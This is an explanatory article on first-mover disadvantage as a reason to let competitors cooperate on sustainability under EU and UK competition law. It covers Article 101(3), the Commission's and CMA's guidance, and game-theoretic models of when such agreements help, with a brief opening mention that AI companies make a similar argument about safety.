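# First-mover disadvantage as a reason to let competitors cooperate on public benefits: the evidence, and its use for AI safety

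## The claim and its place in competition law

In competition policy, first-mover disadvantage is the loss a firm expects if it adopts a costly responsible practice before its rivals do. Companies and some competition authorities cite it as a reason to let competitors adopt such a practice together, even though the law forbids most agreements between competitors. The argument developed around environmental and social aims. AI companies now make a version of it about safety, saying that none of them can slow down or hold back alone.

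Organic wine growers in Occitanie, in the south of France, illustrate the problem. Inflation has made their customers more sensitive to price, and most wine drinkers know little about what sustainable production costs. The organic growers earn less than conventional ones, and some may give up, which gives conventional growers a reason not to convert alone. In 2025 the growers and their buyers proposed to set indicative prices that would cover the cost of organic production plus a margin of up to 20% of that cost. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, gave a favourable opinion under a special rule for farm products, according to *Antitrust and ESG* (2025) by the law firm De Brauw. Most other industries have to meet stricter conditions, so the argument is harder to make there.

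### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the claim runs as follows:

1. The responsible practice costs more than the ordinary one.
2. Buyers will not pay the difference.
3. Rivals will not follow a firm that goes first.
4. So no firm starts.
5. So the firms need an agreement.

The argument depends on factual assumptions about costs, customers and rivals, and any of them can be wrong in a given industry. Some responsible practices pay for themselves. Some buyers have a high willingness to pay, meaning the most extra they would pay for a product made more responsibly. Rivals sometimes copy a leader because they fear looking worse. The prediction that no firm will go first can be checked by looking for firms that did.

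Step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps. Even if every firm in an industry is holding back for fear of being undercut, the same firms might agree on very little once they are allowed to cooperate, or a law might work better. Supporting step 5 therefore requires separate evidence about what firms do when they are allowed to make such agreements.

The whole argument rests on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the sale. *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the example of vehicles, which benefit their drivers but expose other people to noise and air pollution without compensation. A buyer who considers only their own use of a product will therefore pay less for a cleaner one than it is worth to everyone together. Firms sometimes spend more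 on reducing such harms than the law requires. Economists call this corporate social responsibility (CSR), and much of the evidence on first-mover disadvantage is about how CSR responds to competition.

### Why the law stands in the way

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. The European Commission restated the reasons in its June 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on agreements between competitors. Competition spurs innovation, widens choice and lowers production costs, and firms that agree on prices or quality among themselves escape that pressure. The Commission treats some agreements as restrictions "by object", which means it does not have to examine their effects. These include price fixing, market sharing, agreements on how to pass the cost of a sustainability standard on to customers, and agreements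 to pressure outsiders into withdrawing products that do not meet such a standard.

Those two prohibitions bear directly on the claim. Competitors may be able to adopt the costlier practice together, but they may not jointly fix the price rise that would pay for it or force the cheap rival they fear to adopt the practice too.

Plenty of cooperation still falls outside Article 101(1). The Commission uses the term "sustainability agreement" for an agreement between competitors that pursues an environmental or social aim, and it offers a "soft safe harbour" to those that set a standard and meet certain conditions. The process of setting the standard must be open to all competitors. Outsiders must remain free to ignore the standard, and participants must remain free to exceed it. The firms may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and latecomers must have access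 to the standard. Finally, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

A standard may bind its participants as a minimum and still qualify. *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) called this a step change for firms worried about first-mover disadvantage. It probably helps when the disadvantage is mild. When it is severe, the final condition limits that help. If the practice raises prices significantly, the participants may hold no more than 20% of the market, which leaves rivals with at least 80% of it free to undercut them. The threshold is unclear, and the lawyers at Slaughter and May complained that the Commission had not explained when a price rise becomes "significant". The Commission does observe that wide adoption can sometimes keep prices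 near their old level. But an agreement will often need an exemption if it includes the rivals that participants fear and the practice is costly enough to make that fear reasonable.

### The four conditions for an exemption

An exemption is permission for an agreement that restricts competition, because its benefits meet conditions set by law. Article 101(3) sets four, and the firms must prove all of them:

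- **Efficiency gains.** The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. Firms that promise cleaner water have to explain how the agreement produces it and estimate how much.
- **A fair share for consumers.** The direct and indirect buyers of the products concerned receive enough of the benefit to make up for the harm to them, so that the overall effect on them is at least neutral.
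- **Indispensability.** Each restriction is reasonably necessary for the benefits, and no other practicable and less restrictive means would achieve them.
- **No elimination of competition.** The firms go on competing vigorously on at least one important matter, such as price.

The Commission addresses first-mover disadvantage when it considers whether an agreement is indispensable. It starts from the position that each firm should decide for itself how to be sustainable, and that agreements are in general not indispensable where demand for sustainable products exists. It allows exceptions where buyers misjudge what a product will save them later, or where regulation leaves part of a problem unsolved. An agreement may also be necessary, "in an initial phase", to stop rivals from free-riding on what the first firm spends to promote a sustainable product and inform consumers about it. The Commission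 adds in brackets that this overcomes the "so-called 'first mover disadvantage'".

Evidence that helps show indispensability tends to make the fair-share test harder to pass. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cleaner process adds €1 to the price of a product, and the average buyer would pay only 40 cents more for it. A firm that goes first will lose sales, so the firms have a case for acting together. But under the agreement the average buyer pays €1 for an improvement worth 40 cents to them, so the agreement falls 60 cents short on the fair-share test. If the average buyer would instead pay €1.20 more, the agreement passes that test, but an authority will ask why the firms needed an agreement to sell something customers want.

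The European Commission addresses this problem in two ways. In a footnote, it accepts that an agreement may be indispensable even where buyers are willing to pay, for example to overcome a first-mover disadvantage or to reach a scale at which costs fall. It also counts "collective benefits", which reach people whatever they think of the product. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the air, so if the cleaner air is worth 60 cents to the average driver, it closes the gap in the example. But the benefit has to reach the buyers themselves. Growing cotton with less water and fertiliser helps people near the fields, while European buyers of the clothes mostly live elsewhere, so the firms would have to rely on those buyers' willingness to pay.

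### One term, several meanings

The economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel, of the University of Amsterdam, objected to the term "first-mover disadvantage" when the Commission consulted on its draft in 2022. Schinkel (2022), in *Response to the public consultation of the "draft revised Horizontal Guidelines"*, pointed out that the Commission had used the term only once and had not clearly defined it. The draft passage mentioned market failures, free-riding and a need for education, then jumped to the conclusion that an agreement would solve them. Schinkel warned that using an important term so loosely invited "confusion, debate and abuse".

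Schinkel also defined a true first-mover disadvantage as a case where a firm's investment in sustainability earns it less than it costs, while rivals benefit without paying. If this spillover to rivals is large enough, every firm waits for another to invest, and sharing the cost could break the deadlock. Schinkel found it hard to think of "even mildly convincing examples". The best candidate was a pioneer that gives consumers a taste for greener products, which all firms can then sell. But the pioneer would probably gain a reputation from this too, perhaps enough to recover its costs.

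The final text of 2023 only partly fixed the problem. The term still appears once in the body, now tied to spending on promotion and information. A footnote gives the example of a company that pays to make consumers aware of a sustainable product, after which competitors launch their own versions into a market that already exists. The example is fairly clear, but the Commission did not define the term or say how much rivals must gain by free-riding, compared with the pioneer's own gain, before an agreement becomes necessary. A second footnote repeats the term without explaining it.

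The footnote's example also differs from the chain of steps set out above. In the example, buyers want the product, and the pioneer suffers because rivals follow. An industry with this problem might need only a shared campaign to inform the public. The Commission considers that such campaigns generally do not restrict competition, as long as they do not advertise specific products. Elsewhere, the Guidelines describe the more familiar worry, that customers will leave for cheaper and dirtier goods, without calling it first-mover disadvantage. The Commission notes that if only two out of ten manufacturers give up their polluting models, self-interested buyers can switch to the other eight.

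This worry was central to the CMA's draft guidance of February 2023, which described a firm that moves to a greener but more expensive input and loses ground to rivals that keep the cheaper one. No firm then has an incentive to switch, and the CMA called the result a "coordination failure" that collaboration could overcome. The final Green Agreements Guidance followed on 12 October 2023, and HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) reports that it largely kept the draft's structure and content while adding detail. The British guidance covers only environmental aims, whereas the Commission's also covers labour rights, living incomes and animal welfare. The British guidance is more generous on climate change, where benefits to all UK consumers may count, not just benefits to those who buy the product, according to the summary in the CMA's *Green agreements guidance*.

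The Dutch authority, the ACM, has gone furthest, though on a different point. Under a policy rule of October 2023, it commits not to act against certain sustainability agreements even where they may be incompatible with the Commission's reading of Article 101. Its disagreement with the Commission has mainly been about who must benefit. De Brauw (2022) noted that by March 2022 the ACM was more willing than the Commission to consider benefits beyond the relevant market and the immediate consumer. In the invented example, benefits to people who never buy the product could then count towards the missing 60 cents. Schinkel regarded the ACM's proposed "citizens' welfare standard" as a watered-down version of the fair-share test, and thought that fully compensating buyers was a better guard against cartel greenwashing, in which firms use a small public benefit as cover for an agreement that mainly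 raises prices or spares them effort.

The legal scholars Galli and Santoni (2026) give first-mover disadvantage a further meaning in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*. They attribute the disadvantage to the law, because firms that coordinate to phase out a dirty input risk liability, while a firm that undercuts them with a dirtier product generally does not. This is a fair complaint about legal risk, but it is an odd account of going first, because a firm that moves alone makes no agreement and so does not infringe Article 101. The argument shows that cooperation is risky, but not whether it was needed.

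### Who relies on the claim, and who doubts it

Companies and their lawyers mostly rely on the cost version. De Brauw tells clients that sustainability efforts may "of course" make cheaper and less sustainable competitors more attractive, and that firms may join forces to avoid the resulting inertia. The competition lawyers Simon Holmes and Maurits Dolmans are among the best-known advocates of more room for such agreements. Holmes's *Revised Draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (2022), written with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, welcomes much in the draft chapter that Schinkel criticised. Dolmans's firm, Cleary Gottlieb, discussed the first-mover example in its comments on the CMA's draft.

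A supporter writing in CeCo's *Competition Law and Sustainability* (2026) cites both lawyers for the legal case and gives a longer list of causes. Each company fears that rivals will undercut it. Consumers cannot tell which products are greener, or distrust the label. They discount future harm too heavily, ask why they should pay if others do not, and buy the cheapest item in the shop, whatever they said beforehand. Only the fear of undercutting is itself a first-mover disadvantage. The other causes explain why willingness to pay is low, and some might have other remedies, such as a label that people trust.

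The same writer anticipates the objection that some firms already sell sustainable products at a profit, and replies that this does not defeat the argument if those products remain niche and often expensive. The reply seems right where the aim is to change a whole industry, but it weakens the original claim that no firm will move first to a claim that too few will follow.

The main doubters are economists, especially Schinkel and two co-authors, Leonard Treuren and Yossi Spiegel. They accept that firms do too little about externalities when they compete, but expect firms to do even less when they are allowed to coordinate. If consumers are willing to pay something for sustainability, firms compete partly on it, and an agreement lets them all avoid the expense. Schinkel did not rule out exceptional cases, but asked that firms be required to demonstrate the first-mover disadvantage concretely,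 and that authorities first consider less restrictive ways to achieve the same benefit, such as a standard run by an independent non-governmental organisation or a public agency.

### The guidance in 2025 and 2026

Authorities have so far had few chances to test the argument. Companies seem to have sent the Commission no sustainability plans for almost three years after it revised its procedure for informal advice in 2022. Its first two letters came in 2025. One concerned port operators, including APM Terminals, that wanted to buy battery-electric container carriers together and set minimum specifications for them. Electric carriers cost more than diesel ones, and chargers from different suppliers are incompatible. The Commission had no objection, provided that the operators capped the demand they pooled, kept the option of buying independently and limited the information they exchanged.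 The other letter allowed German car companies and a supplier to negotiate patent licences as a group. In both cases the Commission thought harm to competition unlikely, so it did not have to decide whether a first-mover disadvantage made a restriction indispensable.

National authorities have been more active. In 2024 the ACM informally cleared agreements on matters such as recycling coffee capsules and making asphalt at lower temperatures, and in 2025 it cleared initiatives in natural stone, textiles and metals. The CMA's 2023 guidance is still current, and Belgium adopted its own guidelines in April 2026. Galli and Santoni compared six EU member states and the UK and found the approaches so different that firms planning to cooperate across borders cannot easily predict the outcome. The Commission shows little sign of moving towards the Dutch position. According to CeCo's contributor, its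 draft merger guidelines of 30 April 2026 again require that benefits reach substantially the same customers who bear the harm. American authorities have been much more hostile to such agreements.

None of these texts establishes that first-mover disadvantage is common, or even that it exists in a particular industry. The authorities have described a possibility and left firms to prove it. The evidence therefore has to show both that firms which go first lose more than they gain, and that firms allowed to cooperate would do more for the public benefit than they would as rivals. If the disadvantage exists but cooperation would not lead firms to do more, the case for an exemption fails. That would leave public regulation, which the Commission ranks as the first remedy anyway.

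## Theory: when going first costs a firm money

Whether competitors would sign an agreement and keep to it depends on how much a pioneer would lose, what each firm would earn if all of them switched, and what a firm would earn by staying dirty while its rivals went clean. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, put these figures in small tables.

### Three games with the same loss for the pioneer

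Suppose two firms each choose between a dirty and a clean way of making the same product. The profits below are invented. In all three columns, each firm earns 10 if both are dirty, and a firm that goes clean alone earns 6.

| | No motive to agree | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| One clean, one dirty | clean 6, dirty 12 | clean 6, dirty 12 | clean 6, dirty 11 |
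| Both clean | 8 each | 11 each | 12 each |

When the firms have no motive to agree, staying dirty is what economists call a dominant strategy, because each firm earns more that way whatever the other does. Beside a dirty rival, a firm earns 10 by staying dirty and 6 by switching. Beside a clean rival, it earns 12 by staying dirty and 8 by switching. Switching together would also lower each firm's earnings from 10 to 8, so permission to cooperate would produce no clean products, even though managers could truthfully complain of a first-mover disadvantage.

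In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. These firms would sign a pact because it would raise each one's profit from 10 to 11, but each would then want to break it to earn 12, so the pact needs enforcement. Repeated dealings can supply a penalty for cheating. If the rival notices the cheating within a year and returns to dirty production for good, the cheat gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later year. A firm then does better to comply if it weighs each year's profit at least half as heavily as the previous year's. This works only if the firms can see what their rivals are doing.

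In a coordination game, each firm wants to go clean if, and only if, the other does too. Both firms going clean and both staying dirty are therefore stable outcomes, or equilibria. Credible assurance that the other will go clean may be enough to move the firms from the worse equilibrium to the better one, but the assurance has to be strong. A firm that thinks its rival will go clean with probability *p* expects 6 + 6*p* from going clean and 10 + *p* from staying dirty, so going clean pays more only if *p* is above 80%.

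An announcement alone may not give a rival that much confidence. A firm that secretly plans to stay dirty earns 11 if its rival goes clean and 10 if its rival stays dirty, so it also has a reason to announce a switch. A signed order for clean machinery is better evidence that a firm will switch.

The order of moves also matters. If one firm in the coordination game switches visibly and cannot easily switch back, its rival will follow, because it earns 12 by following and 11 by not following. The pioneer's loss lasts only until the rival switches. If that takes a year, the pioneer loses 4 in the first year, gains 2 in each later year, and breaks even after three years. In the prisoner's dilemma the rival never follows, because it earns 11 by following and 12 by not following. So in the coordination game, where an agreement would be easiest to keep, the usual claim that rivals will not follow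 a pioneer is false, except during the delay.

The economist Johannes Paha (2023) made the same distinction in *Sustainability Agreements and First Mover Disadvantages*, using a model in which the managers of two firms decide whether to adopt a sustainable technology. He found that an agreement can help the firms select the better equilibrium in a coordination game, but must have the structure of a hardcore cartel in a prisoner's dilemma. Hardcore cartels fix prices or divide up markets, and they tend to need ways of catching and punishing cheats because their members are always tempted to undercut one another. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore be asking a competition authority to approve, for a good purpose, the kind of monitoring and punishment it normally tries to stop.

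A system for monitoring compliance can also hold firms back. Schinkel warned in the *Response to the public consultation* that a firm offering a greener product than its group had agreed would be a kind of cartel defector, and that the system could help the others hold it to the agreement.

*When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021), by the economics consultancy Oxera, uses similar tables and tries to reconcile lawyers who want more room for agreements with economists who distrust them. In its opening example, two dirty firms earn 50 each, while a lone clean firm earns 25 and its dirty rival earns 60. If both go clean, they earn 50 each, provided that buyers will cover the extra cost once every firm charges it. Oxera noted that the total is then 100, compared with 85 when only one firm is clean. But the firms also earn 100 together when both are dirty, which is how they start.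 They gain nothing by switching, so even in this favourable example they have little reason to sign an agreement, and each could earn 10 more by breaking it.

Oxera then cut the payoff from a joint switch to 30 each, which leaves the firms with no motive to agree. It called this the "virtue-signalling" outcome, in which both firms can blame competition law for not switching even though they prefer things as they are.

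In another of Oxera's examples, buyers like the clean product enough that each firm gains by offering it. Competition makes both firms clean, although they would agree to stay dirty if they could. Oxera pointed out that this is also a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm defects from an outcome that both prefer. There is no first-mover disadvantage here, and the public benefits from the defection. So firms have to show both that they are in a prisoner's dilemma and that the outcome they want to reach is the clean one.

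### Where the loss comes from

The simplest source of first-mover disadvantage is **cost without demand**. The clean product costs more, and buyers leave rather than pay the difference. Oxera's example is the supermarket chain Lidl, which tried in 2018 to sell only Fairtrade bananas in its German and Swiss stores. Competitors did not follow, customers showed too little interest, and Lidl brought the cheaper bananas back. This is good evidence that a firm can lose by going first. But because Lidl switched alone, we can't tell what the supermarkets would have earned if all of them had switched. The case is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all have gained by switching together, and with an industry that had no motive to agree.

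Higher cost without extra demand does not seem to explain, on its own, why a joint switch would be profitable. If all firms bear the same extra cost, pass it on exactly and lose no sales, their profit only returns to 10. To reach 11 they need something more, such as a price rise larger than the extra cost. Schinkel described how that could happen without any agreement on prices. Firms typically withdraw their cheapest products jointly, and those products had held down the prices of the more expensive ones. Once they are gone, prices and profits on the remaining products rise, and people who were already buying the cleaner product pay more for it too.

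A **spillover to rivals** is a benefit that one firm's responsible investment gives to its rivals, who did not pay for it. A spillover adds to the firms' combined earnings, whereas a dirty firm that gains customers when a clean rival raises its prices is only taking sales from that rival.

Suppose a campaign for clean products costs 5 and brings in 3 for the firm that pays for it and another 3 for its rival. Neither firm will run it alone, because it would lose 2. If the two split the cost equally, each pays 2.50 and receives 3. If the campaign brought the rival only 1, the combined gain would be 4 and even a joint campaign would lose money. If it brought the paying firm 6, that firm would run it alone, even though its rival would benefit without paying. Cooperation therefore helps only when the campaign costs more than the paying firm would gain but less than the two firms would gain together.

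This is essentially Schinkel's definition of a true first-mover disadvantage, which excludes most of what companies mean by the term. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) models two competing firms with such a spillover. In the model, joint decisions on sustainability raised investment above the competitive level only when the spillover was large relative to how readily buyers switch between the firms' products.

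Oxera also treated spillovers as the key, but was more generous about where to find them. It listed five sources:

- costs that firms have in common, such as a shared network;
- the reputation of the whole industry, as when Swedish travellers began to feel ashamed of flying;
- a sincere wish among firms to see a social goal achieved;
- a threat such as climate change that would hurt every firm's profits;
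- the prospect of clumsy regulation, as when French legislators moved to ban domestic flights on routes with a fast enough train.

By contrast, Schinkel (2022), in *Sustainability and Competition Policy*, denied that altruism, an existential threat, low willingness to pay or a well-meaning chief executive is enough to create a first-mover disadvantage. Schinkel and Oxera disagree less about altruism than it seems. Oxera acknowledged that a firm has to care about its rivals' efforts as well as its own, because a firm that cares only about its own record gains nothing from theirs. Few companies have shown much sign of caring about their rivals' efforts.

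Shared costs are easier to document. Two Czech mobile operators that shared a network needed seven sites where they had used ten, and cut their energy bills and emissions. But Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2022) note in *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences for Sustainability* that savings like these already count as an ordinary benefit of cooperation. Such savings therefore do not explain what is special about sustainability.

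Industry reputation and the threat of regulation seem the best candidates on the list. One airline's clean-up could make a ban less likely for all airlines, but the airline that paid for it would get only part of the benefit. The public gains only if the ban would have been worse than what the airlines did to avoid it.

Schinkel also objected that if firms free-ride on investments, they may free-ride on any agreement to cooperate. Somebody has to set up the agreement, report honestly and do their share, while the others benefit anyway, so forming it could be "just another" first-mover disadvantage.

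**If buyers cannot verify that production is clean**, a firm cannot charge extra for it, even when they would happily pay. Schinkel and Spiegel mention that people may hear that some firms in an industry have invested without being sure which. The pioneer then pays for a good name that its rivals share, which is a spillover problem. A trustworthy label would let the pioneer keep the credit. Running a label has fixed costs, so firms may need to share one, but they can do so without withdrawing any product.

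Sometimes buyers can see the difference but misjudge what it is worth to them. The European Commission gives an invented example in which all the makers of washing machines agree to phase out their least efficient models, about 35% of sales. People who used to buy those models pay at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer gets the money back within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and the machines still on sale last at least five years. Advertising had failed to persuade buyers of this. Buyers who refuse to pay more in such a case are mistaken about their own interests, and the agreement can pass the fair-share test largely because of what they save. Schinkel objected to the reasoning in the draft Guidelines, asking why anyone should expect firms to know what is best for their customers and to act on it.

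The remaining source is **buyers who care only if others switch too**. Someone may feel foolish paying extra for humane chicken while everyone else buys the cheap kind, and ashamed to buy the cheap kind once everyone else has stopped. Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022), in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, argue that a firm introducing a greener product alone can then face a first-mover disadvantage that may justify cooperation. Demand for the greener product grows as more firms offer it, which can produce a coordination game. Their model can have two equilibria when there is a social norm, but it has only one when buyers ignore what others buy, so firms then have no scope to coordinate.

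### The missing 40 cents

The tables so far omit the buyers, whom the fair-share test protects. If a clean product again costs 1.00 euro more to make, but each buyer now values a clean unit at 0.60 euros, no firm moves alone. An agreement that passes the full cost on to buyers leaves each of them 0.40 euros worse off, so it fails the fair-share test.

It passes only if each buyer also gains at least 0.40 from everyone else's switch. If *c* is the extra cost, *w* the value a buyer puts on their own clean unit and *v* the value to that buyer of all the other buyers switching, the case for an agreement requires

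*w* < *c* ≤ *w* + *v*.

If *w* is below *c*, no firm can cover its costs alone. If *w* + *v* is at least *c*, buyers do not lose from a joint switch. When both conditions hold, an agreement can be both necessary and fair to buyers. The reasoning resembles that of the shared campaign, except that here the benefits spill over from buyer to buyer. *Ticking the boxes on a green self-assessment, and the risk of greenwashing*, Oxera's follow-up on the Commission's draft, distinguishes spillovers among firms, which give them a reason to cooperate, from spillovers among consumers, which help the agreement pass the fair-share test.

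The window can exist because clean air is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Suppose there are a million buyers and *v* is 0.55. One person's switch is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to each of the others, so nobody has reason to pay more than 0.60 for their own clean unit. But if they all switch, each pays 1.00 and gets 1.15 in value, a gain of 0.15.

Each buyer would do even better as the only one who refused, getting 0.55 of cleaner air without paying for it. The buyers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Firms resolve it by withdrawing the dirty product, which removes the option of refusing. The Commission accepts this argument in principle. It says that an agreement to phase out a polluting technology may be necessary where consumers are unwilling to pay for a costly green one.

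However, the agreement has to cover most of the market. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number of people who switch, about 73% of buyers (0.40 divided by 0.55) have to switch before those who switched break even. Firms outside the agreement would still offer the dirty product for a euro less.

The firms also need a reason to sign. If they raise the price by exactly 1.00, their margin per unit stays the same, and their profits fall if some customers stop buying. If they raise it by 1.10 to profit from the switch, *v* has to be at least 0.50. Every extra cent of profit taken from buyers narrows the allowable range of *v*, so a spillover between the firms, such as a better reputation for the industry, would make their case more believable. Oxera observed that agreements in markets with little or no willingness to pay may attract suspicion because the commercial reason for them is not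 obvious.

Proving that *v* is large enough is harder than explaining why it might be. Buyers reveal something about *w* when they choose between a clean and a dirty product, but they can't buy everyone else's switch, so their purchases don't reveal *v*. In *Incorporating Sustainability Benefits in Competition Analysis*, Roman Inderst (2022) separated willingness to pay with other people's choices held fixed from willingness to pay for a change in those choices, and urged great care with the second. Consumers never have to pay that second amount, so a survey answer costs them nothing.

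It is also unclear which wishes about other people's purchases should count. A driver may want the neighbours to use cleaner fuel because they all share the same air, or may just disapprove of how the neighbours live. A survey may also count the same value twice, because people who say their own clean unit is worth 0.60 may already be including its benefit to others, and may include that benefit again when asked about everyone switching.

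Local harms can be measured without surveys. Inderst lists three ways to do this: the effect of pollution on prices in related markets, what people spend to protect themselves, and studies of the cost of illness. These methods measure actual damage to buyers, but they cannot show whether competitors should be the ones to correct it. Existing pollution standards are the result of a political process that weighed costs and fairness, and legislators can compensate those who lose out, which a competition authority cannot do. Inderst therefore suggests asking firms why the current standards and environmental taxes are not enough.

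The test gets much harder to pass as the benefit spreads to more people who don't buy the product. Suppose 80% of the people who breathe the cleaner air buy the product, one unit each, and everyone benefits equally. A total benefit of 0.50 euros per unit then gives buyers the 0.40 euros they need. If only 1% of those who benefit are buyers, as could easily happen with greenhouse gases, the total has to reach 40 euros per unit. *Who moves first?*, by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, makes the same point about the Commission's draft. It says that buyers probably get only a small fraction of the climate benefit to society, which may also take a long time to arrive. Agreements on local air or water pollution therefore have a better chance than agreements on the climate, at least in the EU, where benefits to people who don't buy the product don't count.

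The example also treats all buyers as alike, but real buyers differ. If half of them value the clean product at 1.10 and half at 0.10, the average is still 0.60, but a firm can go first and make a profit by selling to the first half. An agreement to withdraw the dirty product would mainly affect the other half, who would each lose 0.90 before counting any benefit from other people switching. So a firm may be able to move alone even when the average willingness to pay is below the extra cost. Schinkel added that people who stop buying when the price rises are easy to overlook, since they are no longer consumers of the product, and thought that the average should probably include them.

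The European Commission concedes that there is little experience with measuring collective benefits. Where figures are unavailable, it accepts other evidence, provided that the gain to the buyers is clearly identifiable and more than marginal. So qualifying cases exist in theory, but firms will probably struggle to show that theirs is one of them.

### Telling the games apart

Schinkel proposed that authorities ask whether a sector is really stuck, whether an agreement would get firms to switch, and whether the agreement must continue to stop them from switching back. The last question separates a coordination game from a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, firms that have switched stay clean after the agreement ends, because they earn 12 by staying clean and 11 by switching back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they gradually switch back. An agreement that firms need only "in an initial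 phase", as the Commission puts it, suits a coordination game. Firms that ask for permanent monitoring and penalties are implicitly describing a prisoner's dilemma.

The history of earlier pioneers also helps show which game an industry is in. If one firm went clean, its rivals copied it, and they all stayed clean, the industry was probably in a coordination game or had no first-mover disadvantage. If rivals held back for years while the pioneer lost money, a coordination game is less likely, unless they expected the pioneer to give up.

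To tell whether the firms have a motive to agree, an authority needs to estimate their profits after a joint switch. Copenhagen Economics recommends starting with what the firms would do without the agreement, using past sales and prices, or surveys where there are no sales to study. A market where the law has already forced every firm to switch would be more informative. If profits there held up or rose, the firms may have an interest in cooperating. If profits fell, the authority would need an explanation for why the firms are offering to switch voluntarily.

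Firms' attitude to regulation is another clue. A law that binds every firm moves the industry to the bottom row of the table and removes the temptation to cheat. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game should welcome it, since they would earn 11 or 12 instead of 10, while firms that would earn 8 should oppose it. If an industry complains of first-mover disadvantage but lobbies against a rule that would remove it, the most likely explanation is that it has no motive to switch at all. This is not certain, because firms may dislike a particular rule for being rigid or badly designed, but they should then be able to name a rule they would accept.

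Evidence about buyers matters most for the coordination game. If demand for the clean product rises as it becomes more common, even when its price and what buyers know about it stay the same, each firm that switches makes switching more attractive to the next. If demand stays flat, the firms need to give another reason why a clean firm would earn more than a dirty one when its rival is clean.

Real industries may not fit any single column, because their firms differ. In the Commission's washing machine example, every producer already makes some efficient models, but the phase-out affects each producer differently, depending on its range. A firm ready for the change might earn 12 after a joint switch, while a competitor with old factories earns 8. The first firm will want an ambitious agreement, while the second will refuse to sign or will insist on a standard low enough to spare its factories.

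## Theory: whether an agreement would deliver more than competition

Even if every competitor is willing to sign an agreement, they still have to decide how strict it will be. The payoff tables gave each firm only two options, clean or dirty, but many real choices are matters of degree, such as how much space to give a chicken. Firms that choose the level together may settle on a lower one than they would have reached by competing.

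### Two firms and two stages

Schinkel and Spiegel examined this possibility with a model of two firms that sell similar products. In the first stage, each firm decides how much to invest in sustainability. In the second, each sees what the other has done and decides how much to produce. The price that firm 1 can then charge is

*p*₁ = *a* + *v*₁ − *q*₁ − γ*q*₂.

Here *v*₁ is firm 1's sustainability level, measured by how much it adds to what buyers will pay. The two firms' outputs are *q*₁ and *q*₂, and *a* is a constant. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable the products are to buyers, and when it is near 0 the firms hardly compete. Each unit costs *k* to make, and reaching level *v* costs *rv*²/2, so each further step costs more than the one before. The firms care about sustainability only because buyers pay for it.

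If the firms compete in the second stage, firm 1 produces

*q*₁ = [2(*A* + *v*₁) − γ(*A* + *v*₂)] / (4 − γ²), where *A* = *a* − *k*,

and it earns *q*₁² before paying for its investment. An extra unit of *v*₁ therefore raises firm 1's output by 2/(4 − γ²) and lowers its rival's by γ/(4 − γ²).

A firm that decides alone ignores its rival's loss. It invests until its own gain from a little more sustainability equals the extra cost:

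2*q*₁ × 2/(4 − γ²) = *rv*₁.

Two firms that decide together subtract what the rival loses:

2*q*₁ × 2/(4 − γ²) − 2*q*₂ × γ/(4 − γ²) = *rv*₁.

When the firms are alike, the subtraction removes a fraction γ/2 of the incentive to invest, or a quarter if γ is 0.5. A firm profits from taking its rival's customers, but for the pair this only moves customers from one firm to the other.

Schinkel and Spiegel compared four arrangements. With *A* = 10, *r* = 2 and γ = 0.5, their formulas give the results below. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

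| What the firms decide together | Sustainability level | Price above unit cost | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.71 | 5.08 | 18.50 | 38.8 |
| Investment only | 1.90 | 4.76 | 19.05 | 34.0 |
| Output only | 3.33 | 6.67 | 18.52 | 29.6 |
| Investment and output | 2.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 | 24.0 |

An agreement on investment cuts sustainability by about 30%. The firms earn more because they spend less. Prices fall slightly because buyers will not pay as much for a worse product. An authority that watched only for price rises would therefore miss the harm.

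An agreement on output has the opposite effect on sustainability. By restricting output, the firms raise their margin on each sale, so each sale is worth more to them. They can no longer win sales by producing more, so they compete harder on sustainability. The four sustainability levels rank in the same order for all the values that Schinkel and Spiegel allowed, and also when firms set prices in the second stage, provided that investment is costly enough. Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025) studied the question in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Can Collusion Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*

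This ranking is awkward for competition authorities, which have been willing to consider agreements on sustainability but not on output or prices. The case for output agreements is fragile, though, because they raise investment only if firms invest first and buyers and rivals can see the result. Schinkel and Spiegel mention a model by Hashimzade and Myles in which firms choose prices and environmental investment at the same time, and a cartel invests less.

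The model also does not imply that competition is enough. In the example, the best level for buyers and firms together is 5, almost twice what competition delivers, even without counting any benefit to outsiders.

### Why the fair-share test does not rescue the agreement

An output agreement makes each product more sustainable but also restricts supply. Buyers can still gain if the improvement raises demand enough that the firms produce more than they would as rivals. In the original model, this required the products to be fairly close substitutes (γ above about 0.56) and investment to be cheap.

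Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare*, revised this condition after allowing investment to also change the cost of making each unit. Buyers now gain only if γ is below about 0.75 and firms have strong reasons to invest. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old requirement of close substitutes came from assuming that *r* was at least 1, and the new paper replaced that assumption with a lower limit that depends on γ. Above 0.75, investment can't be cheap enough to help buyers without violating the model's other conditions.

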